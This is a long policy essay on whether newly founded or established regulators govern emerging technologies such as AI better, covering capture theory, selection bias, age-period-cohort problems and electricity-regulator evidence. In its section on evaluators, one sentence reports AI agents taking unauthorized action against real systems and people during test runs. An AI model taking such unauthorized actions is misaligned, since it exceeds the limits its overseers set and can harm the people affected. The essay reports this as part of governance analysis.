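# Do newly founded institutions govern emerging technologies better than established ones?

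## What counts as a new institution, and what does governing better mean?

When a technology outgrows the rules that cover it, a government has to decide whether to found a new body to govern it or give the work to an existing one. Governments have faced this choice over telephones, nuclear power, fertility treatment and the internet, and now face it over artificial intelligence (AI). *A Research Agenda to Inform Policy Design for a New Digital Regulator* (Lenhart and Ramzanali, 2026) counts, for the United States alone, more than 20 papers, books, bills and other works that propose a new federal regulator for AI and the technology industry, or analyse such proposals.

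A new institution is a body that a government founded to govern a technology, and it is judged on roughly its first ten years. An established institution existed before the technology became a policy problem and took responsibility for it later. By these definitions, the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock-market regulator, was a new institution in the 1930s and is an established one when it deals with digital assets today.

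### Four ways to assign the work

The most visible option is to create a new body. *When should public bodies exist?* (Gill and Dalton, 2023) uses Britain's Human Tissue Authority, which oversees the use of human organs and tissue, as its example of a body that ministers set up after a scandal to show they were acting.

A government can instead extend the mandate of an existing body, meaning the tasks and powers that a law or government decision gives it. Stix (2021), in *Foundations for the future*, expected the European Union's AI Act, then a draft, to rely partly on this approach, with national market surveillance authorities, which already check products on sale, also checking AI systems.

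Replacing or splitting an old body is more drastic. In 1995 the US Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission, a regulator from the railway age, and created a Surface Transportation Board inside the Department of Transportation to carry out its remaining functions (Lewis 2002, *The Politics of Agency Termination*). Finally, a government can put a new unit inside an old organisation. The Office for Local Government began as a unit of the British ministry responsible for local councils.

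The Special Competitive Studies Project, in its *AI Governance Authority Options Memo* (2023), expected a standalone AI agency to be the most expensive option to set up, because it would have no personnel, computing or legal departments to borrow. It also expected such an agency to take longer to start. An office inside an existing agency could avoid much of that delay and use its host's legal powers. But the host might press the office to fit its AI work to the host's existing mandate, and other agencies might then doubt the office's neutrality.

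It can be hard to say whether a body is new. *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010), a study of US agencies, settled doubtful cases by looking for a new name, a different organisation chart and new leadership. It treated a merger or a split as the end of one organisation and the start of another. Lewis did not count an agency as dead if it had only changed its name or moved whole into a larger one. Under rules like these, the Interstate Commerce Commission died in 1995 and the Surface Transportation Board was created, although much of the work carried on. The Board is better described as a successor body, meaning one that is new in law but has staff, files or powers from the body it replaced. Its early record is therefore weak evidence about what happens when an organisation starts from nothing.

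### Regulators, evaluators, standards bodies and coordinators

Bodies that govern a technology also do different jobs. A regulator makes and enforces rules, so it needs legal authority to demand information and to punish. An evaluator tests and advises, so it needs access to the product and needs staff who can test it, but it doesn't need to issue fines. The UK's AI Security Institute is an evaluator. In July 2026 it published an account of nineteen events, across ten test runs, in which AI agents took unauthorized action against real systems and people.

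Governments have mostly given evaluation bodies the power to look for such faults, but not to order companies to fix them. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers places that have AI rules but no leading AI developer. Almost every evaluation body it identified lacked the power to act on its own findings.

A standards body writes technical specifications, which companies mostly adopt by choice unless a law or contract requires them. It depends on engineers from the industry, so having many company employees at its meetings is not in itself a sign of trouble. A coordinating body tries to stop other organisations from duplicating or contradicting one another. Stix's example is the European Data Protection Board, which links national data protection agencies. It mainly needs a way to bring its members together,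 but Stix warns against assuming it has no power. Once it agrees on a common position, efforts outside that position lose support, and the members with the most resources are likely to have set it.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index of national arrangements, has separate items for a coordinating body, an authority with regulatory powers, a safety institute, and output such as guidance or enforcement decisions. This separation is sensible because a comparison of fines issued by a two-year-old evaluator and a fifty-year-old regulator would mostly reflect their mandates rather than their ages.

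### Four yardsticks

Ideally, "better" would refer to results, such as fewer accidents, less fraud and wider access to a useful technology. But these are hard to attribute to any one body. MDRAN's *Regulatory Faultlines* (2025), an Australian policy brief, describes measures of regulatory effectiveness as immature and often about outputs instead of outcomes. They may count inspections, for example, even though the aim is to prevent accidents. Four properties of the institution itself are easier to observe, though each can be misleading.

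**Capture** is the steering of a regulator's decisions towards the interests of the industry it regulates and away from the public's. Researchers can count how many senior staff came from regulated firms or left for them, and measure how far final rules moved towards what the industry had asked for, but neither measure proves capture. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) sets three requirements for a diagnosis: an account of the public interest that could be shown to be wrong, a shift in policy away from that interest, and intentional action by the industry that plausibly caused much of the shift. A decision that happens to profit an industry does not alone meet this test, nor does a commissioner's move to a company they once regulated.

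Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture from strong capture. Under weak capture, the public still benefits from regulation, but less than it would without capture. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation, or with an entirely new agency and policy. Only strong capture is an argument for founding a new agency. Why capture happens, and whether it grows as an agency ages, are separate questions from how to recognise it.

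A regulator's de facto independence, the freedom it has in practice, can differ from the independence its founding law grants, so scoring the law alone can be misleading. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Structuring Regulators* suggests that how easily employees move between jobs may matter as much as formal structure.

**Capacity** covers the staff, money, expertise, information and legal powers that an institution can use. Budget per regulated firm is a reasonable first measure. A regulator with £10 million has £500,000 per firm if it oversees 20 firms, but only £5,000 if it oversees 2,000. This figure is misleading when firms differ greatly in size, and it doesn't measure expertise, so a comparison should also report the share of staff who are technical specialists and the number of unfilled posts.

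**Legitimacy** is the belief, among those affected, that an institution has the right to decide. Surveys of trust are an obvious but imperfect measure of it. They sometimes favour bodies at a distance from ministers. Gill and Dalton report that the British public trusts many such bodies, including NHS England, more than the departments that sponsor them. MDRAN distinguishes legitimacy from credibility, the confidence that a regulatory system achieves its purpose, but trust mixes the two. A company may accept that a regulator has the right to decide and still think it incompetent. Surveys are also less useful for very young bodies, because many respondents will never have heard of them.

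**Speed** needs two measures. One is the time from the decision to govern something to the first binding action, such as a regulator's first enforcement order. The other is the time from the appearance of a new problem to a response. A new body could easily be slower on the first measure, since it has to hire people and find a building, and faster on the second. The choice of start and end points also matters. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, note that the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty, took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force, so it took either three years or eleven, depending on whether one counts to the end of negotiations or to entry into force.

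A design that improves governance on one measure can worsen it on another. The Special Competitive Studies Project considered staffing an AI authority with fellows on short loan from companies and universities. They would add to capacity by bringing current knowledge at lower cost. But they would also review products while expecting to return to the industry, which creates a risk of capture, and they would take institutional knowledge with them when they left. Whether such a body governs "better" depends on the relative weight given to capture and capacity, which statistics can't determine.

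### Why a plain comparison misleads

Even with perfect measures, comparing the average scores of new and established bodies would give a poor answer, because governments do not assign problems to them at random.

Policymakers often reorganise regulators after a failure. *Structured to Fail?* (Carrigan, 2012) describes how they overhauled the regulators responsible after the financial crisis, the Gulf of Mexico oil spill and the nuclear meltdown in Japan. In Britain, the Cabinet Office tells departments to create a new body only as a last resort, after they have considered doing the work in-house, giving it to an existing body or using a temporary one (*The Approvals Process for the Creation of New Arm's-Length Bodies*). The new body's function must also pass at least one of three tests: it is technical and needs outside expertise, it demands absolute political impartiality, or it involves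 establishing facts independently of ministers. A minister confirmed in March 2026 that the policy still stood, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Arms Length Bodies* (2026). Gill and Dalton object that government should use a public body whenever it is the best option, even if others would do. Under the policy, new British bodies get an unusual set of tasks, those that no existing organisation could comfortably take on.

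In a hypothetical case, two bodies each receive 100 safety problems, but the government sends most of the hard ones to the new body. Comparing their results could then be very misleading.

| | New body | Established body |
|---|---|---|
| Hard cases solved | 40 of 80 (50%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Easy cases solved | 18 of 20 (90%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| All cases solved | 58 of 100 (58%) | 72 of 100 (72%) |

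The new body solves a larger share of both hard and easy cases, by ten percentage points each, yet its overall success rate is 14 points lower. If both bodies had received 50 hard and 50 easy cases and solved them at the same rates as before, the new body would have solved 70% and the established one 60%. This correction is easy to calculate if someone has recorded how hard each case was, but real governments seldom do.

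Selection can also make new bodies look better than they are. If a government founds one at the worst moment of a crisis, things will probably improve afterwards whoever is in charge, and the new body will get the credit.

Survivorship is a separate problem, because institutions that have closed drop out of the sample. Herbert Kaufman's 1976 study found that only 15% of the US agencies that existed in 1923 had disappeared by 1973, but Lewis points out that Kaufman's sample left out every agency that opened after 1923 and closed before 1973. Lewis followed 426 agencies created from 1946 onwards and found that 251 had closed by the end of 1997 (59%, although the article gives 62%). Boin and colleagues found that only 16 of 63 federal organisations from the early New Deal, President Roosevelt's programme of the 1930s, still existed in 2007. Judging these organisations by the survivors would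 leave out about three-quarters of them.

There is little evidence that the missing agencies were the bad ones, which would make old agencies look better than they deserve. In *The Politics of Agency Death*, James, Petrovsky and colleagues studied British executive agencies, which carry out departments' day-to-day work, between 1989 and 2012. Agencies that did badly against their targets were no more likely to be closed, and their replacements performed no better. Ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had created. Lewis likewise found that changes of political control were a main cause of closure in the United States. Agencies may therefore survive more through political protection than competence, so it is hard to say whether the missing closures make old agencies look better or worse than they should.

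The most stubborn difficulty is separating the effects of an agency's age, its founding era and the current period, a problem public health researchers know well. Bijlsma, Daniel and colleagues (2017), in *An Assessment and Extension of the Mechanism-Based Approach*, define an age effect as change that comes with growing older, a period effect as change that comes with calendar time, and a cohort effect as a lasting difference between generations, usually from shared early experience. For regulators, an age effect might be routines becoming harder to change, a period effect might be a financial crisis that hits every agency at once, and a cohort effect might be the lasting influence of how legislators in a certain decade wrote founding laws.

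An agency's age *A* is always the current year *P* minus its founding year *C*. Now take some score *Y*, say independence from industry, and fit the usual straight-line model:

*Y* = η + α*A* + β*P* + θ*C*

Here η is a constant, and α, β and θ are the effects of one more year of age, calendar time and founding date, respectively. Because *A* − *P* + *C* is zero for every agency, adding any number to α and θ and subtracting the same number from β leaves every prediction unchanged.

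If regulators' scores drop by one point for each year since founding, two different explanations fit the data perfectly. In the first, ageing lowers a regulator's score by one point a year and nothing else matters (α = −1, β = 0, θ = 0). In the second, ageing has no effect, but every agency's score falls by one point each calendar year, and agencies score one point higher for each year later they were founded (α = 0, β = −1, θ = 1). Only the first is a reason to replace old regulators, and a larger sample of the same kind would not show which is correct.

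Researchers can partly separate the effects of age, period and cohort. *Some simulations of age-period-cohort analysis applying Bayesian regularization* explains that only the straight-line trends are inseparable, while bends and jumps can be told apart. If agencies founded in 1935, 1970 and 2000 all had a dip in performance in their sixth year, age would be the likely reason. Researchers can also measure the factors through which age is supposed to act, such as a growing share of staff with industry careers. Bijlsma and colleagues found that this approach needs a complete set of such factors, which they think is unlikely in realistic settings, and that a hidden common cause can bias the result.

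### Three ages to keep apart

Even a clean estimate of "age" could refer to the age of the organisation, the legal regime it applies, or the technology. In 1995 the Surface Transportation Board was a new organisation with an old body of law and an old technology, the railway. A market surveillance authority that applies the AI Act is an old organisation with a new law and a new technology. A third combination, common in AI, is an old organisation applying laws written without the technology in mind. Schwab and colleagues found that four in five of the governing bodies they mapped had mandates older than general-purpose AI (models that can perform many different tasks), and that three-quarters of the binding instruments did not define it.

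If such a body does badly, its age is only one possible cause. The statute may give it no power over the product, or the technology may be so new that nobody yet knows how to test it. A new body would then struggle just as much. A fairer comparison would hold the law and the technology constant, using a statute that takes effect on the same day in several countries, some of which assign it to a new body and others to an established one. Even then, the countries would have chosen which kind of body to use, presumably with some idea of how good their existing regulators were.

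## Do regulators become captured as they age?

One common argument for founding a new regulator is that old ones grow too close to the industries they oversee. The best-known version is in the political scientist Marver Bernstein's *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955), which described how American regulatory commissions weakened over time. If such decline is normal, a government facing a new technology has good reason to avoid its older regulators. But a new regulator would have only a temporary advantage, and none if industries can shape it before it opens.

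### The life cycle

Bernstein divided a commission's life into four phases: gestation, youth, maturity and old age. During gestation, a popular movement campaigns for a law against some abuse by an industry. Weingast (1978), in *A Representative Legislature and Regulatory Agency Capture*, cites the Grange farmers, who fought for the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) to regulate the railroads, and the Progressives, who supported creating the Food and Drug Administration and the Federal Trade Commission. In its youth the commission regulates energetically because the movement still supports it. Then the movement fades, but the industry remains and has a strong interest in every decision. By maturity, which Bernstein also called "the process of devitalization", the commission has few active supporters outside the industry, and in old age it mostly serves the firms it ought to control.

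The idea is older than Bernstein's book. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, wrote to a railroad president advising him not to seek repeal of the law that created the ICC, which was then five years old. Olney expected the Commission to lean further towards "the business and railroad view of things" as it got older. The letter influenced Bernstein, and later writers have often quoted it as proof of capture. Carpenter and Moss point out that it is only a prediction by someone with an interest in the outcome.

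This account does not depend on age itself. Posner (2014), in *The Concept of Regulatory Capture*, finds the life-cycle image misleading because people grow old without anyone attacking them, whereas Bernstein was describing firms taking over an agency. Weingast adds that Bernstein never specified how a change in political support alters an agency's decisions, or why the movement has to fade.

Posner (1974), in *Theories of Economic Regulation*, had already asked why an industry strong enough to take over a regulator couldn't stop the legislature from creating one. He also asked why customers don't capture the regulator, since they care about its decisions too. The ICC regulated railroads, truckers and barge lines, which competed with one another, and Bernstein's theory doesn't predict which of them an ageing ICC would favour.

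The same paper contains a different reason to expect decline. A legislature works by negotiation among many members, which gets much harder as its workload grows, and adding members only makes it harder. The legislature creates an agency when it cares about a problem, but as other problems arrive, it no longer has the capacity to monitor the agencies it created earlier. On this account, a regulator could decline even if the industry did nothing to influence it. Founding more agencies might make matters worse, since they would all compete for the same limited legislative attention.

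### Capture from the start

The Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually obtain their own regulation, which works mainly for their benefit from the outset. Firms may want subsidies, but they often prefer barriers against new rivals, because new entrants would share any subsidy. They may also want curbs on substitute products or official help in fixing prices. Each voter loses too little from these favours to study them, while the industry gains enough to give politicians votes and money in return.

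Stigler tested the argument on state weight limits for trucks in the early 1930s. Trucks competed best with railroads over short distances, so railroads had most to gain from strict limits in states where the average rail journey was short. Stigler also expected looser limits where farmers owned many trucks and where roads were good. The data fitted these expectations, though the effect of road quality on limits for six-wheel trucks was not statistically significant. Together, the three factors explained about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with the railroad, but 14,000 if it served only one.

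This is good evidence that industries influence laws. It is weak evidence about ageing, because the limits came from state laws at one moment and Stigler did not follow any agency through time. It also does not justify a rule covering most regulation. Even an admiring essay on the economics website ProMarket, written for the article's fiftieth anniversary, lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses.

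Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, note that Stigler's article never used the phrase "regulatory capture". Posner's 2014 chapter would not apply it to these cases either, since it reserves the term for firms that defeat an agency and excludes laws that legislators passed to help firms. The difference matters when deciding whether to replace a regulator. A new agency might help if firms have subverted the old one against the legislature's wishes, but if the legislature wanted to protect the industry, it would probably give the new agency the same job. Stigler similarly argued that the only way to get a different Interstate Commerce Commission was to change the political support behind it.

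The historian Gabriel Kolko described the best-known cases of industries welcoming their regulators. *Railroads and Regulation* (1965) argued that the railroads were leading advocates of federal regulation because their private agreements to hold prices up kept collapsing. *The Triumph of Conservatism* (1963) made a similar argument about other industries, including meat packing, where the large packers supported federal inspection that also bound their smaller competitors.

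Other historians disagreed. McCraw's (1975) literature review, *Regulation in America*, cites Lee Benson's finding that railroad men supported regulation somewhat reluctantly. Albro Martin argued that ICC decisions in the decade after 1906 starved the railroads of capital and began their long decline, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the commission worked for them. McCraw thinks Martin gave too little weight to competition from cars and trucks. Still, an industry can support, or at least accept, a new regulator without being able to control what it later does.

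The ICC's early years fit several accounts. Posner's 1974 paper reports considerable evidence that a major purpose of the original 1887 act was to support the railroads' cartels by banning the selective discounts that undermined them. Later amendments were less favourable to the railroads, notably the Hepburn Act of 1906, which let the ICC set maximum rates. This is the reverse of Bernstein's sequence. The economists Robert Spann and Edward Erickson found that regulation at first lowered short-haul rates, raised long-haul rates and reduced the combined gain to shippers and railroads. They concluded that the public could not have been behind the act. Weingast replies that nobody had claimed the whole public was behind it. The farmers who campaigned for the act had suffered from high short-haul rates and may well have gained.

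For airlines, the date of capture depends on how it is measured. Stigler observed that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new trunk airline to start since the Board's creation in 1938, which suggests that it protected existing airlines from the start. But Weingast points out that when William Jordan compared fares in regulated and unregulated markets, he found a negligible difference in the late 1940s. Regulated fares became noticeably higher only about a decade later, when the Board was roughly twenty years old.

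### How a secret bargain can last

No court will enforce a firm's promise to reward a regulator for leniency. Most economic models before the late 1990s nevertheless assumed that the two sides could make a binding deal, at a cost. *The Life Cycle of Regulatory Agencies* (Martimort, 1999) dropped that assumption and examined when both sides would keep the deal without outside enforcement.

The model has three long-lived players: a political authority such as a legislature, an agency that gathers information for it, and a regulated firm. Because the agency and the firm deal with each other repeatedly, each can punish a broken promise by refusing to cooperate in future. A secret deal between them survives if the loss of future cooperation outweighs the gain from cheating today. This depends on how much the players value the future, what each knows, and how far the rules limit the firm's influence.

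The legislature can design the agency's rewards and the firm's regulation so that neither gains from a secret deal, but these safeguards have drawbacks. De Chiara and Schwarz (2021) write in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* that Martimort aimed to explain why regulation becomes less efficient over time. An ageing regulator could perform worse without anyone taking a bribe, because the legislature has had to restrict it more tightly.

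A simpler model than Martimort's shows why the future matters. Suppose a regulator can stay silent about a fault in every period, and its silence is worth *R* to the firm. The firm pays the regulator *b* afterwards. If the firm ever fails to pay, the regulator never stays silent again. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight the firm gives to the next period compared with the present one.

When the payment falls due, the firm has already had its benefit and could simply keep *b*. But it would then lose a gain of *R* − *b* in every later period. The present value of those gains is

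δ(*R* − *b*) + δ²(*R* − *b*) + … = δ(*R* − *b*)/(1 − δ).

The firm pays only if *b* is no larger than this, and the condition simplifies to

*b* ≤ δ*R*.

So δ*R* is the largest payment the firm can credibly promise. Suppose *R* is 10 and the regulator needs at least 5 to make silence worth the risk of exposure. Capture fails if δ is 0.3, because the firm can credibly promise only 3, but succeeds if δ is 0.9, because the firm can then promise up to 9.

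The weight δ reflects both the firm's patience and the chance that the regulator will survive to the next period. A patient firm might give the next period a weight of 0.9 if it is sure the regulator will survive. If the regulator has only a one-in-three chance of surviving, the weight drops to 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.3, and the same firm can no longer buy its silence. A regulator with a fixed and certain closing date is even safer from capture. The firm has no reason to pay in the final period, so the regulator won't stay silent then. With no future deal to lose, the firm has no reason to pay in the period before either, and the same reasoning rules out a deal in every earlier period.

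The formula does not include the regulator's age. A sixty-year-old agency that everyone expects the government to abolish would be hard to capture in this way, while a new agency with a secure future would be vulnerable from its first day. Bernstein's life cycle requires a further assumption, such as that firms grow more confident of an agency's survival the longer it lasts, or that the two sides need time to learn whom they can trust.

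A short life also protects a regulator only if firms' relationships with its officials end when it closes. A firm that expects to deal with the same officials in a successor body still has a relationship to protect. In the model of De Chiara and Schwarz, individual officials come and go while the firm remains. An official who finds evidence that a product is dangerous can hide it, and the firm can reward the official with a job. Because hiring is public, the next official can see that the firm rewards leniency. A bribe has to stay secret, so it can't build the same reputation. Closing an agency every ten years might do little to weaken such a reputation if the industry kept the same hiring habits after each closure.

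The legislature could instead pay the regulator a bonus for each fault reported. In the illustration, a bonus of more than 4 would raise the price of the regulator's silence above 9, which even the patient firm couldn't pay. De Chiara and Schwarz find that such bonuses become too costly when firms are very patient or meet their regulators often. They prefer to bar only officials who reported no evidence against a firm from joining it. A government could apply this rule to an old agency as easily as to a new one.

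### What happened to real agencies

Weingast proposed that regulators can recover as well as decline. In the "political cycles" model, politicians respond to whichever groups reward them at elections, and agencies follow the politicians. The industry dominates when the public loses interest, but policy can turn back towards the public if a mass movement returns. The Federal Trade Commission revived its consumer protection and antitrust work after years of sheltering small businesses from competition, and the Federal Communications Commission began to encourage competition with the Bell telephone system from 1965. The table compares who benefits under this model, Bernstein's model, and "cartel-by-design", Weingast's term for the view that industries design their own regulators.

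| | After a reform movement wins a regulator | When public interest fades | If public interest returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life cycle | The public | The industry | The industry |
| Cartel-by-design | The industry | The industry | The industry |
| Political cycles | The public | The industry | The public |

Weingast tested the three accounts using agency budgets. Weingast argued that an agency needs more money to serve a scattered group, such as consumers, than an organised industry, so its funding should show whom Congress wants it to serve. The study compared average annual increases across budget categories in five areas: consumer product safety, workplace safety, trade practices, food and drugs, and nuclear power. The results were evidence against both the life cycle and cartel-by-design accounts. The political cycles account fit the budgets best everywhere except at the Food and Drug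 Administration, where none of the three fit.

Weingast called these results tentative, with good reason. The budget series covered three years at the Consumer Product Safety Commission, five at the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, six for the nuclear regulators, eleven at the Food and Drug Administration and thirteen at the Federal Trade Commission. No series followed an agency from its founding to old age. The two safety agencies were new, so their budgets could provide evidence against cartel-by-design but could hardly show later decay. The test of whether an old agency can recover rests mainly on the Federal Trade Commission, which was already fifty when its series began. Budgets may also rise because of inflation or a heavier caseload, and the Atomic Energy Commission's spending is harder to interpret because it had to promote nuclear power as well as regulate it.

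*Regulatory Administration and Organizational Rigidity* (Meier and Plumlee, 1978) came closer to a direct test of Bernstein. It followed eight US regulatory agencies over their entire lifetimes and found that they did not necessarily lose political support, become more captured by their industries or become more rigid as they aged.

This is strong evidence against a law of decline, but much weaker evidence against a tendency to decline, because there were only eight agencies. Suppose each agency had a 70% chance of becoming more captured as it aged. Seven or more of the eight would do so only about a quarter of the time, so a researcher would usually see a mixed picture. A wave of consumer politics in the 1960s could also have hidden or reversed some decay as the agencies aged.

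Later research supports the idea that attention matters. Moss and Carpenter's *Conclusion* to *Preventing Regulatory Capture* describes work by Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer on the US Mine Safety and Health Administration. Political leadership and public concern about mine safety, as well as the industry's influence, affected how strictly the agency enforced its rules. An existing regulator can therefore become tougher if politicians and the public want it to, so replacing it may be unnecessary.

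### Independence from whom?

European research seems at first to contradict Bernstein, since it links age with greater independence. *De facto independence after delegation* (Maggetti, 2007) compared 16 regulatory agencies in Western Europe using fuzzy-set analysis. In this method, researchers score how far each case belongs to a category, such as "independent in practice", and then look for conditions, or combinations of them, that regularly accompany the outcome. Legal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. An agency's stage in its life cycle mattered, as did its membership of European networks and the number of "veto players", political actors who can block a policy change.

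Independence from politicians differs from independence from industry, however, and *The independence of regulatory authorities* (Gilardi and Maggetti, 2010) measures the two separately. Its indicators of independence from politicians include partisan appointments and political influence over the agency's budget. Those for industry include the adequacy of the budget and board members' outside professional work. Both sets cover job moves and frequency of contact.

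Gilardi and Maggetti's analysis associates age with high independence from politicians. The agencies most independent of industry were those that took an active part in European networks of regulators, which gave them expertise, information and allies. The concluding summary does not separate the two kinds of independence and lists age as a positive influence on both, but the analysis links age only to independence from politicians. This work is therefore not evidence that older regulators resist capture better.

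Freedom from politicians might even make capture easier. It protects a regulator from a minister who wants to do a favour for a company, but it could also mean that nobody in the legislature notices when the regulator becomes too lenient. Gilardi and Maggetti suggest that an agency cannot answer to both politicians and industry, so one with little independence from politicians should have a lot from industry. If the reverse is also true, agencies that gain independence from politicians as they age might come under more industry influence. But they did not find systematic capture among the agencies they studied, and data on 16 agencies at a single point in time can't show whether the older ones changed with age or were different from the start.

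The result about networks is more encouraging for new regulators, because even a young agency can join a network and learn from regulators abroad, which may reduce its reliance on the firms it oversees.

### How good is the proof of capture?

To show that capture rises with age, researchers must be able to recognise it at each age, and much of the older research did this badly. Stigler recommended inferring a regulation's intended effects from its actual ones. But Carpenter and Moss quote the economist Roger Noll's warning that all regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find some.

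One proposed example of capture is a US limit on cotton dust in workplaces. Once large firms had paid to comply, they stopped asking for changes, and the economist W. Kip Viscusi inferred that they valued the rule as a barrier to new competitors. He may be right, but the rule might also have lasted because changing American law is difficult or because the public supported it. Older regulations have had more time to gain satisfied beneficiaries, so people who reason this way will tend to find more capture in older regimes whether or not it is there.

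Scholars can also mistakenly find capture in new bodies. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission, then in its first year, refused to expand the range of frequencies open to broadcasters. Scholars long treated this as a classic case of established stations keeping out rivals. Moss and Carpenter report that David Moss and Jonathan Decker found essentially no evidence of improper influence by broadcasters in the historical record. Every major interest group, including listeners and manufacturers, had supported the decision because it kept costs down and protected the quality of existing broadcasts.

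A young technology regulator can look captured for two other reasons. Nolan McCarty, in work that Moss and Carpenter also summarise, shows that when a field is complex, regulators who pursue the public interest may still favour firms because they need information that only the firms have. American Heritage's *The Regulatory Agencies* also suggests that US commissions often seemed to fail because the reformers who sponsored them had expected too much. A regulator could then appear to decline as it aged even if its work had stayed the same.

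*A theory of soft capture* (Agrell and Gautier, 2010) describes how dependence on firms' information can turn into capture. In its model, a regulator must pay to produce its own evidence about a firm, while the firm offers less accurate evidence for free. A regulator short of staff will be tempted to relay the firm's evidence. This kind of capture seems at least as likely in a new body still building its expertise as in an old one.

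Some of the best recent evidence comes from revolving doors, the movement of staff between regulators and industry, because researchers can follow individual careers. Among the studies that De Chiara and Schwarz review, Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) found that US patent examiners granted more patents to the law firms they later joined. The difference was smaller when outside events such as recessions made hiring less likely. Later patents also cited the patents granted to these firms less often, which suggests that the examiners had applied a lower standard. This evidence is more convincing than a count of job moves because it connects the prospect of a job with the examiners' decisions.

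Other studies suggest the opposite. Lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission who later joined law firms were, if anything, slightly more aggressive in enforcement, perhaps because tough enforcement advertised their skill. Those who went on to work in Washington, however, tended to be more lenient. All this research compares people rather than young and old agencies, so it can't show that revolving doors get worse as agencies age.

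The direction in which people move between government and industry may matter more. In Brazilian health procurement, officials who later joined private suppliers had bought products at lower prices. But when people moved from suppliers into government, the government bought more from their former employers and paid higher prices. A new regulator of a technical industry may have to recruit many of its first experts from the firms it will oversee, while an established one can rely more on staff it has trained itself.

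## How long does a new regulator take to become competent?

After a new regulator hires experts, they have to learn to work together, and firms, courts and ministers have to start taking its decisions seriously. The best statistical evidence on how long this takes comes from electricity regulation in developing countries. It suggests that a regulator brings little measurable benefit in its first year and a substantial benefit after three years, and that the benefit keeps growing for more than ten years. But part of this pattern may reflect the age of the law or the time it takes to build power stations, rather than what the regulator has learned.

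### Why age might help or hurt

*Social Structure and Organizations* (1965), by the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe, introduced the term "liability of newness" for the tendency of young organisations to fail more often than old ones. Their staff have no predecessors to learn from and have to work out who decides what, often among strangers who don't yet trust one another. Young organisations also lack settled relationships with the outsiders they depend on. For a regulator, this might mean that firms don't know what information it will demand and that no court has ruled on its powers.

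Stinchcombe was explaining why organisations close, which is different from explaining why they perform badly, since political protection can keep a weak regulator open.

Hannan and Freeman (1984), in *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change*, argued that reliability and rigidity have the same source. People prefer to deal with organisations that act consistently and can account for their decisions. This requires repeating the same routines, which gets easier with age, but well-practised routines are hard to change. An old organisation that changes its mission, its lines of authority or its core technology loses some of the protection of age and for a while faces risks like those of a new one.

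An established regulator that takes on a new technology therefore faces a dilemma. If it applies its old routines, it stays reliable but may misjudge the technology, whereas if it reorganises, it loses some of the experience that made it attractive. However, the eight US agencies that Meier and Plumlee followed did not necessarily become more rigid as they aged.

A regulator also needs a reputation. Daniel Carpenter's *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001) argues that the US Post Office and Department of Agriculture won the freedom to pursue their own policies in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries because their officials became known for doing valuable work that nobody else could do. According to Carpenter, these officials also had supporters in many different groups, which made it politically risky to overrule them. The Interior Department mostly did not win the same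 freedom. On this account, an agency has to earn much of its de facto independence.

Reputation doesn't have to grow steadily with age. Carpenter's later book, *Reputation and Power* (2010), is about the US Food and Drug Administration. In the early 1960s one of its reviewers, Frances Kelsey, held up approval of thalidomide, a sedative that turned out to cause severe birth defects. The episode greatly raised the agency's standing, and Congress strengthened its powers over new drugs in 1962. Federal officials had been policing medicines since 1906, so this boost came after more than fifty years, from a rare test that the agency happened to pass.

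### Electricity in 28 developing countries

A regulator's reputation is especially important in electricity. A government facing an election wants low prices, and a company that has built a power station can't move it elsewhere. Investors therefore worry that the government will hold prices below cost once they have built a plant. An independent regulator is meant to reassure them, but they have little reason to trust it until they have seen it approve an unpopular price rise.

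In *Regulatory effectiveness*, Cubbin and Stern (2004) tested whether regulation led to more generating capacity per person in 28 countries in Latin America, the Caribbean, Asia and Africa between 1980 and 2001. They chose countries that were likely to be short of power, so that more capacity would be an improvement. Their model resembles earlier ones for telecoms and controls for national income, government debt payments and the size of industry. It also gives each country its own baseline, so that hydroelectric capacity in a country with large rivers, such as Paraguay, isn't attributed to good regulation.

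The regulation score runs from 0 to 4, with one point each for an electricity law, a regulator separate from the ministry, funding from licence fees, and freedom from civil service pay scales. The model uses this score and the regulator's age to predict the logarithm of generating capacity. A coefficient *c* therefore means a capacity difference of 100 × (e^*c* − 1) per cent, compared with having the same score but no regulator under an electricity law.

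| Age of regulator | Coefficient | Extra generating capacity per person | *t*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 0.090 | 9% | 1.5 |
| 1 to 3 years | 0.187 | 21% | 2.4 |
| Over 3 years | 0.353 | 42% | 4.4 |

Statistical significance usually requires a *t*-value above about 2, so the first-year figure could easily be chance. Cubbin and Stern describe the last effect as 35% by reading the coefficient directly as a percentage, which is accurate only for small coefficients.

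They also fitted a smooth curve, on which the benefit peaks when the regulator is about 15 years old. A curve of this shape reaches half its peak after a little over four years and nine-tenths after about ten. Only Costa Rica had a regulator older than 15, so there is little evidence for the decline after the peak.

The later versions of the study support a long period of improvement. Cubbin and Stern (2005), in *Regulatory effectiveness and the empirical impact of variations in regulatory governance*, concluded that the benefit grew for at least three years and probably for more than ten. Cubbin and Stern (2006), in *The Impact of Regulatory Governance and Privatization on Electricity Industry Generation Capacity*, concluded more firmly that it grew for more than ten years.

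The size of the benefit is less certain. In the 2004 model, unexplained differences in one year largely persisted into the next, which makes the results look more significant than they are. An alternative model addressed this by including the previous year's generating capacity. It implies a long-run gain of about 30% for regulators over three years old, but finds no significant effect for those aged one to three.

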